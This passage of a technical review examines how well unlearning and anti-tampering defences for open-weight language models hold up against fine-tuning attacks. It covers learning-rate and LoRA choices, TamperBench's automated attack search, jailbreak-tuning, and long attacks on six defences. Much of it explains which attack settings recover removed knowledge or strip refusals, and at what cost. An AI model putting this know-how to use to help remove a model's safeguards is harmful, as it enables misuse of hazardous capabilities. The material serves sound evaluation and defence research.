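where $x_j$ is the activation of the input and $\delta_i$ the error signal at the output. If the retain text hardly ever activates input $j$, the gradient is close to zero and fine-tuning leaves the weight where unlearning put it. FRP deliberately makes its changes in such places. The argument is weaker for AdamW, which scales small gradients up, and it fails once the attacker's data includes forget-set text that activates those inputs.

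Yet training on the forget set alone also failed, leaving RMU at 0.038. The attacker had access to the forgotten data, so the problem was probably too little training. One epoch on 400 examples has a tenth as many steps as one epoch on 4,000, and halving the learning rate had already stopped the default attack. Ten epochs on the forget set would have been a fairer comparison. The result also varies between models. Another RMU model in the same study, also made from Llama-3.2-1B, went from 0.056 to 0.420 after one epoch on the forget set alone.

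More epochs of the default attack brought back more from every method:

| Epochs at $10^{-5}$ | Never-trained reference | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.649 | 0.200 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

The study concludes from this that the knowledge can eventually be recovered whichever unlearning method was used. By the tenth epoch, however, the reference model can complete more than a third of each answer, even though it had not learned the answers before the attack, so a good part of the scores in the last row comes from new learning. The unlearned models still score at least twice as high as the reference.

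The two tables together show that a higher learning rate can replace longer training only when the steps are small. Two epochs at $10^{-5}$ and one at $2\times10^{-5}$ have the same summed learning rate and give similar results. Ten epochs at $10^{-5}$ and one at $10^{-4}$ also have the same sum, but the ten-epoch attack takes NPO to 0.820 with its utility intact, while the one-epoch attack takes it to 0.134 and damages the model. The sum is therefore a badly misleading guide to an attack's strength when the steps are large.

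All of these runs use a single seed, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. The jump in RMU's score is much too large to be explained that way.

### Checking that the attack works

*Distance Is Not Enough* excludes an attack unless it raises at least one model's extraction strength by at least 0.10. An attack that recovers nothing from any model can't be used to show that one of them is robust. Eight of the 18 attacks pass. AdamW at $10^{-4}$ falls just short, with a gain of 0.099 on RMU, so four of the five optimizer settings fail under this rule, although the study counts three.

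The reasoning can be put as odds. Let $s$ be the probability that the attack would succeed if the knowledge were still in the weights, and suppose that it always fails if the knowledge is gone. After a failure,

$$\frac{P(\text{gone})}{P(\text{still there})}=\frac{P_0(\text{gone})}{P_0(\text{still there})}\times\frac{1}{1-s},$$

where $P_0$ is the probability before the experiment. If $s=0.9$, a failure makes removal ten times as likely relative to hiding. If $s=0$, it changes nothing, however many times the evaluator repeats it.

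One way to estimate $s$ is to run the attack on a model where it should succeed. Here, that model is RMU. Without it, the default attack would have failed the 0.10 rule, because NPO gained only 0.052 and FRP 0.058, and it would have been unclear whether the methods were strong or the attack was weak. When the attacker's data teaches the target material directly, an undefended model can serve as the control, since the training should visibly change it.

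FRP had the lowest score of the three methods in all eight attacks that passed. It also started with much lower utility than RMU (0.405 against 0.581), which could have made it look robust. But among versions with similar utility, the attack still recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times less from FRP than from RMU.

A control can also weaken evidence that looks good at first. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, took TOFU models that had been through one of 14 unlearning methods and gave them a further treatment called margin calibration. The margin of a correct token is

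$$m=\log p(\text{correct token})-\log p(\text{strongest wrong token}),$$

which is positive when the correct token is the model's first choice. They measured it at the point in each answer where the model is least certain. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, unlearning stopped while the margin was still above that of the never-trained reference. Their explanation, which fits most of the methods, is that the unlearning loss stops pushing a token down once its probability is small, while training on the retain set holds it up. Margin calibration keeps pushing until the margin reaches the reference's level or falls below it.

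One of their attacks leaves the weights alone and instead optimizes a string of 100 artificial input tokens. The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order:

| Unlearning method | Without margin calibration | With margin calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| NPO | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| SimNPO | 0.441 | 0.039 |
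| CRNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.473 | 0.018 |
| UNDIAL, which imitates a less confident copy of the model | 0.314 | 0.250 |

Yin and colleagues count all five rows as wins for margin calibration. The third and fourth rows are good evidence, because the attack worked before calibration and failed after it. The first two rows are not good evidence, because the attack had already failed on the uncalibrated models. Fine-tuning on 20 examples recovers 0.429 and 0.348 from those models.

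They also tried an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the model to raise the margin directly. This attack averaged 0.154 on the calibrated models, less than the 0.179 from ordinary fine-tuning, and they conclude that knowing the defence doesn't help. The attack could equally be a poor one, since they report no results for it on uncalibrated models.

Passing the control is necessary but not sufficient. A defence can make one setting fail without removing any knowledge, as TAR did, and an attack tuned on an undefended model may be the wrong one for a defended model. The evaluator therefore has to search for attack settings on the defended model as well.

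### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Yin and colleagues describe full fine-tuning as the strongest attack in their sweeps. Their own figures don't support this. In the main comparison, the attacker trains Llama-3.2-1B on 20 of the 400 forgotten examples and the test uses others. These are averages over the 14 methods:

| Attack on 20 examples | Without margin calibration | With margin calibration |
|---|---|---|
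| LoRA, $r=8$ | 0.414 | 0.179 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.401 | 0.128 |

LoRA recovered more than full fine-tuning from 12 of the 14 uncalibrated models, usually by a small margin. With 50 examples, the averages across five of the methods were 0.452 for LoRA and 0.442 for full fine-tuning. The claim seems to rest on the difference that calibration makes, which was largest under full fine-tuning with 50 examples (0.260). But that difference also grows when an attack does badly against the calibrated models, so it doesn't measure the attack's strength.

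Calibration also badly damages the models, lowering their average utility on TOFU from 0.27 to 0.11 on the same evaluation. Their low scores are therefore only partly a success.

Yin and colleagues also prove a limit on what any attack can achieve with steps of bounded length. Let $\Delta$ be the model's average margin minus the reference's. If the attacker takes $N$ steps, each no longer than $\eta H$, then

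$$\Delta_{\text{after}}\ \le\ \Delta_{\text{before}}+\eta N G H+\tfrac12 L\,\eta^2 N H^2+c.$$

Here $G$ is the steepest slope of the margin anywhere the attacker can reach, $L$ limits how quickly the slope can change, and $c$ is a small correction (below 0.1 at their settings) for replacing the strongest wrong token with a smooth average. The proof assumes the worst case, in which every step points straight up the slope. Each step can then raise the margin by at most its length times $G$, plus a curvature term, and the bound sums this over $N$ steps.

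The bound covers both LoRA and full fine-tuning, each with its own $H$, so it can't be used to tell which is the stronger attack. It is also very loose. In three LoRA attacks measured step by step, the margin rose by 102.0, 7.2 and 1.0, while the bound allowed 12,641, 335 and 53. It guarantees nothing about those models, but the terms with $\eta$ and $N$ show that an attack with small enough steps, and few enough of them, must fail against any model whose margin starts well below the reference's.

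A fair comparison needs a separate learning-rate search for each kind of attack, and Yin and colleagues report no search for either. A rough calculation shows why one rate won't do for both. Under full fine-tuning, Adam's first step moves each weight by about $\eta$. Under LoRA it moves the entries of $B$, which start at zero, and the effect reaches the weights through the correction $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. If the entries of $A$ have typical size $a$ and random signs, each weight changes by about

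$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\sqrt{r}\,a\,\eta=\frac{\alpha a}{\sqrt r}\,\eta.$$

With $r=16$, $\alpha=32$ and $a=0.02$, this is $0.16\,\eta$, about a sixth of the change under full fine-tuning. This suggests that LoRA needs a higher learning rate but doesn't establish it, because the ratio shifts as $B$ grows and a change confined to 16 directions can have more effect than its size implies.

The best measurement of how the best learning rate differs between full fine-tuning and LoRA comes from work on a related problem, making a model hard to fine-tune for any purpose. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) replace each feed-forward block with a deep, narrow network that computes nearly the same thing, then attack the resulting model by fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. Full fine-tuning did best at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$,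 reaching a loss of 2.499, and diverged at $10^{-4}$. LoRA did best at $3\times10^{-4}$, ten times that rate, with a loss of 2.638. Comparing the two only at $10^{-4}$ would have wrongly suggested that LoRA was the stronger attack on this model. A control on the undefended model would not have caught the mistake, because that model trained normally at $10^{-4}$.

This doesn't make full fine-tuning stronger in general. Sakamoto and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, which limited it, and they measured adaptation to new text rather than recovery of old knowledge. Full fine-tuning can in principle always reverse the unlearning exactly, while LoRA can do so only in cases like the TRIAGE evaluation, where the unlearning was itself a low-rank change to the same matrices. But a defence may have been trained against only one of the two methods. TAR, for example, was trained against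 full fine-tuning and failed against LoRA. With a few dozen examples, LoRA may also do less damage to the rest of the model, because it can change the weights in only a small number of directions.

The practical answer is to run both, each over its own range of rates, and report the higher result. With five rates each, that makes ten runs, all of which count towards the attack budget.

### Capping the learning rate

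If a low learning rate can make an attack fail, a company that fine-tunes models for customers could forbid high ones. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, after an experiment with Google's Gemma-2-2B-it. Their defence uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They chose 20 features that are active mostly on hazardous biology. When enough of the tokens in a prompt activate these features, the defence sets them to a large negative value, without changing the model's weights.

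The attack trains for ten epochs on the WMDP-Bio test questions, so it teaches the model the answers as well as recovering them. At $10^{-5}$, the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU rose quickly and ended above that of the original model after the same training. The accuracy of an RMU model with the feature defence added stayed near 25% throughout.

Muhamed and colleagues then repeated the attack at $10^{-6}$. Accuracy barely changed in any of the models, including the RMU model, which had recovered quickly before, and the original model, which had no defence. Because the attack barely affected even this undefended control, the run provides no evidence about the defences. It does show that one setting can decide the outcome. Someone who had tested only the RMU model at $10^{-6}$ might have reported that it withstood ten epochs of training on the test itself.

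If a provider capped the learning rate as a safeguard, an attacker could still train for longer or submit the fine-tuned model for another round. Ten epochs at $10^{-6}$ have the same summed learning rate as one epoch at $10^{-5}$, and in *Distance Is Not Enough*, doubling the epochs did about as much as doubling a low rate. The provider would have to limit the rate and the number of steps together, across all of a customer's jobs. It would also have to fix the optimizer and LoRA's $\alpha$, which can raise the effective rate without changing the nominal one.

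Such limits would also hinder ordinary customers. Muhamed and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ in another experiment to teach Gemma a set of news articles and the Harry Potter books, and a cap at $10^{-6}$ would have ruled that out.

A cap on the learning rate can work only where the provider runs the training. The feature defence has the same limitation, and Muhamed and colleagues present this defence as protection for models that customers use through a provider's interface. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can choose their own learning rate and delete the code that suppresses the features.

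## TamperBench: searching for the strongest attack automatically

The strongest settings for an attack depend on the model, the optimizer and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning, so an evaluator has to search again whenever one of these changes. TamperBench, a benchmark and software toolkit from 2026, automates the search. Hossain and colleagues used it to attack 21 open-weight models, with 40 trial runs for nearly every pair of model and attack. They mostly measured whether a model answers harmful requests, not whether it has recovered removed knowledge, but the same kind of search can be used to evaluate unlearning.

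### Models, attacks and scores

The models have 0.6 to 8 billion weights and belong to the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had modified to resist attacks, one of them with TAR. Each model faces nine attacks:

- Two train on harmless text from books, with LoRA or with full fine-tuning. They represent users who weaken a model's safeguards by accident.
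- Two train on harmful requests with compliant answers, again with LoRA or full fine-tuning.
- One trains on a French translation of the harmful examples.
- Three use jailbreak-tuning, which adds a set phrase or framing to the harmful examples so that the model learns to comply when it appears.
- One leaves the weights alone and optimizes artificial input tokens.

After each attack, an automatic grader called StrongREJECT scores the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific, convincing help. Hossain and colleagues measured capability with 560 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, each with up to ten possible answers.

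For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 while lowering the MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. For the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the worst-case harmfulness score was between 0.86 and 0.90. One of the jailbreak-tuning attacks did best on 14 of the 21 models, though its average of 0.84 was only slightly above the 0.82 for plain full fine-tuning on harmful examples. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, more than any other defence.

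A low score doesn't always mean a model has strong safeguards. Across the harmful attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, although they refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

### How the search proposes settings

TamperBench searches over settings for eight of the nine attacks. It skips the search for the attack with artificial tokens because a single run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. For the others, the search picks a learning rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$, one of six step limits from 16 to 1,024, a constant or cosine schedule, and one of three conversation layouts. For LoRA attacks, it also picks one of four ranks. The optimizer, the batch size of 16 and the 1,350 training examples stay the same. The settings also specify a single epoch, which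 would end after 85 steps, but the training software normally gives precedence to the step limit, so the longest runs probably go through the data about 12 times.

Even at a single learning rate, a LoRA attack has $6\times2\times3\times4=144$ possible combinations, far more than 40 trials can cover. The search tool, Optuna, therefore uses earlier results to choose later settings. Hossain and colleagues describe its method only as Bayesian. Unless the user selects another, Optuna uses a method called the tree-structured Parzen estimator, which works as follows:

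1. It picks the settings for the first ten trials at random. TamperBench has it draw learning rates on a logarithmic scale, so that about a third fall within each factor of ten.
2. It ranks the finished trials by score and puts the best tenth in one group and the rest in another.
3. For each setting, it estimates how common each value $x$ is in the good group, $l(x)$, and in the rest, $g(x)$.
4. It draws 24 candidate values from $l$ and keeps the one with the highest ratio $l(x)/g(x)$.
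5. It runs the attack with the chosen values, adds the score to the list and returns to step 2.

The ratio is a sensible guide because of Bayes' rule. If $\gamma$ is the share of trials in the good group, then

$$P(\text{good}\mid x)=\frac{\gamma\,l(x)}{\gamma\,l(x)+(1-\gamma)\,g(x)},$$

which increases with $l(x)/g(x)$. The search therefore favours the values that are most likely to give a good result, judging by the trials so far.

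With only 40 trials, those judgements rest on very little data. After 20 trials, the good group contains just two trials, so one lucky run can steer the search for a while. Optuna also treats each setting separately by default, so it is slow to find settings that work only in combination, such as a low learning rate with many steps.

The search also works only if attacks get different scores. If every attack so far has left a model at 25% on a four-choice test, their ranking is only noise, and later trials are no better than random ones. An evaluator can reduce this problem by having the search maximize the probability of the correct answer, which also reflects partial recovery.

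### Choosing among attacks that damage the model

Optuna tries to maximize the harmfulness score and takes no account of capability. Hossain and colleagues apply the capability limit afterwards. From the 40 trials, they discard those that cost the model more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score, then report the most harmful of the rest. With three invented trials, the choice looks like this:

| Trial | Harmfulness | Loss of MMLU-Pro score | Outcome |
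|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 40% | Discarded |
| B | 0.82 | 6% | Reported |
| C | 0.60 | 1% | Kept, but weaker than B |

Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Raising the limit from 10% to 20% increased the reported harmfulness, most noticeably for two of the smaller Qwen models.

Applying the limit only after the search can waste trials. In the invented example, the search treats A as the best result and looks for more settings like it, although the evaluator will discard those too. A model given 40 trials may therefore have far fewer useful ones. Including the limit in the search's objective, for instance by giving a low score to any trial that exceeds it, would direct more trials to attacks that stay within the limit.

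The limit also depends on a noisy measurement. A model that answers 45% of 560 questions correctly is allowed to lose 4.5 points, and the sampling error of its score is about 2.1 points. The TAR model started at 18%, so it was allowed to lose only 1.8 points, with a sampling error of 1.6. Some strong attacks on TAR may therefore have failed the test by chance, which would make TAR look more robust than it is.

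### How many trials are enough

The number of trials belongs to the attack budget as much as the number of steps does. Suppose that a share $q$ of the settings in the search range would break a defence, and that an evaluator tries $n$ settings at random. As with repeated runs of a single attack, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-q)^n$:

| Share of settings that work | 5 trials | 40 trials |
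|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 87% |
| 20% | 67% | over 99.9% |

If 5% of settings break the defence, an evaluator who tries five at random will usually report that it held. With 40 random trials, the evaluator still has a 13% chance of missing the weakness, and reducing that chance to 5% takes 59 trials. A guided search should do better if similar settings give similar results, but the figures for random search are a useful guide when no early trial has succeeded.

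A share as small as 5% is realistic. For example, a defence might fail only at learning rates between $2\times10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$, with a cosine schedule and at least 256 steps. Those learning rates cover 13% of TamperBench's range on a logarithmic scale. Half of the schedules and half of the step limits qualify, so the share is $0.13\times0.5\times0.5$, or about 3%. Forty random trials would find a working combination about three times in four.

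Running more trials won't test settings outside the search range. In the retest by Qi and colleagues, the attack that consistently defeated TAR used a long warm-up, which TamperBench's search doesn't vary. The search does include lower learning rates and a cosine schedule, which might serve the same purpose, but part of TAR's advantage could come from leaving warm-up out of the search.

Hossain and colleagues tested two other ways of widening the search, using 70 trials of a LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding two more optimizers did not improve the best score of about 0.63. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised it to about 0.70.

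### Tuning the defence as well

A developer whose defence fails such a search can object that the defence was badly tuned. Hossain and colleagues first applied seven defences to three models, mostly with the settings from the original papers. The defences either severely damaged the models or left them about as harmful after the attacks as undefended models. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, and the harmful attacks still reached average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70.

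But several of these defences were designed for much weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues created a weakened LoRA attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples in the training data. At a batch size of 16, that is about 20 presentations of a harmful example. The full-strength attack can run for 16 times as many steps with 50 times the proportion of harmful data, so it can present about 800 times as many harmful examples, counting repeats.

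They tested two defences, each on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Booster trains a model so that one step of harmful fine-tuning improves its harmful answers as little as possible. TAR-V is another team's version of TAR, and its simulated attacker takes a single step of plain gradient descent instead of 64 steps with AdamW. For each model, the experiment had three stages:

1. A 40-trial search found the strongest version of the weakened attack on the undefended model.
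2. A 30-trial search found the defence settings that best withstood that one attack.
3. New 40-trial searches looked for the strongest weakened and full-strength attacks on the defended model.

Tuning helped against the weakened attack. These are the improvements that Hossain and colleagues single out, as harmfulness scores after the attack:

| Defence and model | Default settings | Tuned settings |
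|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR-V, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

In five of the six combinations, the tuned defence also damaged the model less. Booster, for example, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points before tuning and by 8 after.

Against the full-strength attack, every score was at least 0.82, with or without tuning, so badly chosen settings don't explain why these defences failed. The experiment changes the number of steps and the share of harmful data together and tests nothing between the two attacks, so it doesn't show where between them the defences start to fail. A defence that works when up to 20% of the data is harmful might still be useful to a company that fine-tunes models for customers and screens their data. TAR-V's failure is also weak evidence about the original TAR, which trains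 against a much stronger attack.

### Why each model needs its own search

The new attack search in the third stage makes these results credible. In the second stage, Hossain and colleagues chose the defence settings because those settings defeated one particular attack, so rerunning only that attack would have overstated the defence's strength. Tuning might have removed the weakness or only moved it to a different learning rate. A new search can distinguish these cases if its range still includes the attack settings that work.

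Using one model's best attack on another has the same bias. A successful attack is still a valid result, but if the attack fails, the second model may be more robust or the attack may need different settings. An evaluator can save effort by making the borrowed attack the first trial of the new search. If the aim is only to show that a defence fails, the search can stop after one successful trial.

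A full comparison of 21 models, with eight attacks per model and 40 trials per attack, takes 6,720 runs, and each run includes training the model and testing it for harmfulness and capability. Testing seven defences on three models adds about as many again. Larger models need more compute, and for their two largest Hossain and colleagues used 30 trials and only one or two attacks. The attacks still succeeded, with scores of 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and up to 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. If they had failed, the shorter search would have been weaker evidence of robustness, because 30 random trials have about a one-in-five chance of missing a weakness that only 5% of settings expose.

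An attacker needs only one model, so they only have to run one search. The six step limits average 333, so 40 random trials would take about 13,300 training steps. Qi and colleagues' estimate for attacks on TAR implies that one H100 chip could do that training in a few hours, if the examples are of similar length. Testing the 40 resulting models would take more time, but many individuals could still run a search like this.

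Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call exhaustive testing of attacks computationally prohibitive. They point out that nobody yet knows which attack settings a rigorous test needs and which are redundant. Results from many searches like TamperBench's could help answer this, for example by showing that some attacks are never the strongest against any model.

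### Applying the search to removed knowledge

Hossain and colleagues list their focus on refusals as a limitation. A model that refuses a request may still have all the knowledge it needs to comply, and the attack only has to change its behaviour. TamperBench's harmfulness scores therefore don't indicate how well an unlearning method would withstand an attack. Removing knowledge could be more or less robust than training a model to refuse.

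The search procedure does carry over. The toolkit already includes the WMDP questions, so an evaluator could have Optuna maximize accuracy on them instead of harmfulness. The training data would have to change, because examples that contain the answers would teach the model the knowledge the attack is meant to recover. Deeb and Roger's independent fact groups would avoid this. A reference model that never learned the facts would need its own 40-trial search. The evaluator should also score the winning attack on fresh questions, since the best of many scores is partly due to luck.

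The capability limit would probably matter less when searching for higher WMDP accuracy than when searching for harmful compliance. Across 48 pairs of models and attacks, Hossain and colleagues found that when MMLU-Pro scores fell, WMDP scores tended to fall too, while harmfulness tended to rise. Maximising WMDP accuracy would therefore tend to steer the search away from settings that damage the model, whereas maximising harmful compliance can steer it towards them.

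### What developers report

Few developers publish any test of this kind. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a report on fine-tuning attacks. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the other nine developers may have run such tests privately, but outsiders have no results to check.

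*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests. Wallace and colleagues assume a technically skilled attacker who can spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy. After what they call "mild hyperparameter tuning", rewarding compliance reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving the model's other abilities. They then trained the model further on biology, with access to a web browser, and on 264 hacking challenges.

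They compared the results with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The hacking training produced at most a slight improvement. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

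OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make the model, rather than whether removed knowledge comes back, so newly taught knowledge counted as much as recovered knowledge. The biology training data included WMDP questions, which would spoil a test of unlearning. OpenAI also concentrated its compute on a few large attacks, whereas TamperBench runs many attacks that each use little compute.

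Both approaches produce lower bounds. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger training sets, better tools or further pretraining might have drawn more out of gpt-oss. They also did not fine-tune the competing open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those. To avoid helping attackers, they published only high-level details of the training, so outsiders can't easily judge how thoroughly they searched for settings. OpenAI got an outside opinion on the method from the evaluation organisation METR (2025), and the model's documentation explains which of METR's recommendations the company followed.

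There is little sign that releases in 2026 have changed the usual practice. The counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) reported in July that developers still measured safety privately, against their own standards, with no obligation to publish the results. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* recommends testing how well a model resists the removal of its safeguards before an open release. Outside researchers have done some of this testing. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, evaluators removed the protections of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 with $500 of fine-tuning and urged developers to publish more systematic safety tests.

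Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of a later model in the same series, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing the weights. Moonshot also described how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this account unusually frank but notes that it appeared in a launch post, not a technical report. Measurements of the model as released can't show how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore by fine-tuning.

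## Continuing the same attack for longer

TamperBench varies many attack settings but stops every run after at most 1,024 steps. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep training. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) ran one kind of attack for 3,375 steps and tested the model along the way. They measured how readily the model gave harmful answers, not whether it recalled removed facts, so their results are only indirect evidence about unlearning.

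### Six defences and one long attack

Zloczower and colleagues first surveyed 15 defences against harmful fine-tuning. They argue that each prepares the model for a limited attacker, such as one who changes the weights by a bounded amount or takes a few training steps. They then tested six of them:

- Vaccine disturbs the model's activations by a bounded amount during safety training, so that the model learns to stay safe despite the disturbance.
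- VAA finds the safety examples that a trial run of harmful fine-tuning makes the model forget, and gives them more weight.
- Booster, which Hossain and colleagues also tested, limits what a single step of harmful fine-tuning can achieve.
- CTRAP simulates one harmful step and trains the resulting model to output an error token in ordinary conversation, so that a real attack should ruin the model.
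- SDD trains on harmful questions paired with good answers to unrelated questions, also so that later harmful training damages the model.
- Sharpness-aware unlearning tries to make unlearning hold for nearby weights as well as for the final ones. Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to suppress harmful answers instead of knowledge.

They applied each defence to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B, and attacked every model at peak learning rates of $10^{-5}$, $3\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. That makes 72 runs on defended models and 12 on the undefended originals. The attack uses LoRA at $r=16$ and trains on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers from the BeaverTails dataset. It runs for three epochs of 1,125 steps each, at a batch size of eight.

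Zloczower and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints (copies of the model) during each run. They gave each checkpoint 1,000 new harmful requests and used a version of StrongREJECT to grade its answers from 0 to 1. They also measured its general capability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

### Harmfulness after three epochs

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with individual increases from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. At the same rate, the harmfulness of Llama-2 with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and its capability score also rose, from 0.451 to 0.537.

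The count of 72 out of 72 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it includes rises as small as 0.022 and every run used the same seed. The near-tie on Llama-3.1 is better evidence that the defences failed there. However, the near-tie may partly reflect the training data, since all seven models learned to imitate the same 9,000 answers, whose quality could limit how high any of them scores.

In most defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, during the same part of training as in the undefended model. These defences therefore failed against an attack about as long as TamperBench's longest, and the next two epochs were not needed to show this.

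VAA on Zephyr is the exception, as its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But the defence had reduced Zephyr's capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack, and capability was 0.378 after the attack at the highest learning rate. StrongREJECT gives low scores to both refusals and useless answers, so the model may have either resisted the attack or been too damaged to give convincing answers.

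In other runs the attacker paid for harmfulness with capability:

| Run at the highest learning rate | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | not reported | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |

CTRAP's trap reduced the model's capability by about an eighth, which would narrowly exceed a 10% limit like TamperBench's. Qwen3 with VAA ended at about the level of guessing. Its harmfulness had peaked at 0.363 earlier in the run, so an attacker would have done better to stop sooner, and the final checkpoint understates what the attack achieved.

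### Doubling the length

The same question about attack length arose in work on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The attacker finds the alteration by taking repeated gradient steps, and a defence can look strong because the attacker took too few. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of steps until the curve levels off, then doubling the number of steps to check that success does not rise. They point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

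*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) retested a defence whose developers had reported 48.4% accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250, and further steps made no difference. The attack had passed the doubling check, yet repeating it three times per image lowered accuracy to 7%, and using a different kind of attack on the remaining images lowered it to zero. When the curve levels off, that attack has run long enough, but a different one may still do better.

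In some evaluations, running the attack for longer barely changes the result. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), going from 100 to 200 steps raised the success rate by 0.02%.

Applying the rule to fine-tuning takes more care. Attacks on images usually have a limit on how far the image may change, which also limits their success. A fine-tuning attacker has no such limit and can damage the model by training for too long, so an evaluator should compare the best usable checkpoint from each run rather than the last.

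The learning-rate schedule can also make a curve level off too early. In the attack by Zloczower and colleagues, the rate rises for 337 steps and then falls along a cosine curve. If it falls to zero, the first, second and third epochs contribute about 54%, 39% and 7% of the summed learning rates. A curve that flattens in the third epoch may do so only because training has almost stopped.

Resuming from the final checkpoint would not solve this. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), which studies pretraining, reports that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is usually too low for much further progress, and that raising it again causes spikes in the loss. A proper doubling check needs a new run of 6,750 steps, with the schedule stretched over the full run.

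Zloczower and colleagues ran no attack longer than 3,375 steps, and they say they cannot tell whether VAA on Zephyr would withstand a longer one. Doubling the number of steps would be most useful in that case, since the other defences have mostly failed already. Sondej and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a learning rate at which recovery levelled off within their ten epochs.

### Early checkpoints are weak short attacks

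The 21 checkpoints look like results for 21 attacks of different lengths. It is tempting to read the curve at step 100 and conclude that a defence withstands a 100-step attack, but the attacker at step 100 is still warming up. For the first 337 steps, the learning rate at step $s$ is

$$\eta_s=\frac{s-1}{337}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the peak. Step 100 therefore runs at about 30% of the peak rate, and step 1 does not change the weights at all. Adding up the rates gives

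$$\sum_{t=1}^{s}\eta_t=\frac{s(s-1)}{674}\,\eta.$$

| Checkpoint | Summed learning rates | Steps at the full rate with the same sum |
|---|---|---|
| Step 15 | $0.3\,\eta$ | less than a third of one step |
| Step 33 | $1.6\,\eta$ | between one and two |
| Step 104 | $15.9\,\eta$ | 16 |

By this measure, a 16-step attack at a constant learning rate could move the weights as far as the first 104 steps of the long run. If an attacker planned for 100 steps, with the same proportion of warm-up and a full cosine decline, the learning rates would sum to about $50\,\eta$. The long run's sum after 100 steps is $14.7\,\eta$.

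Early checkpoints also miss the benefit of the declining learning rate. Large steps late in training keep the weights jumping around a good solution, while smaller steps let them get closer to it. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) found that models from the middle of long cosine runs had substantially higher loss than models given the same amount of training in shorter runs with settings suited to their length. Those experiments trained small models from scratch, and nobody seems to have measured how large the effect is for attacks on unlearned models.

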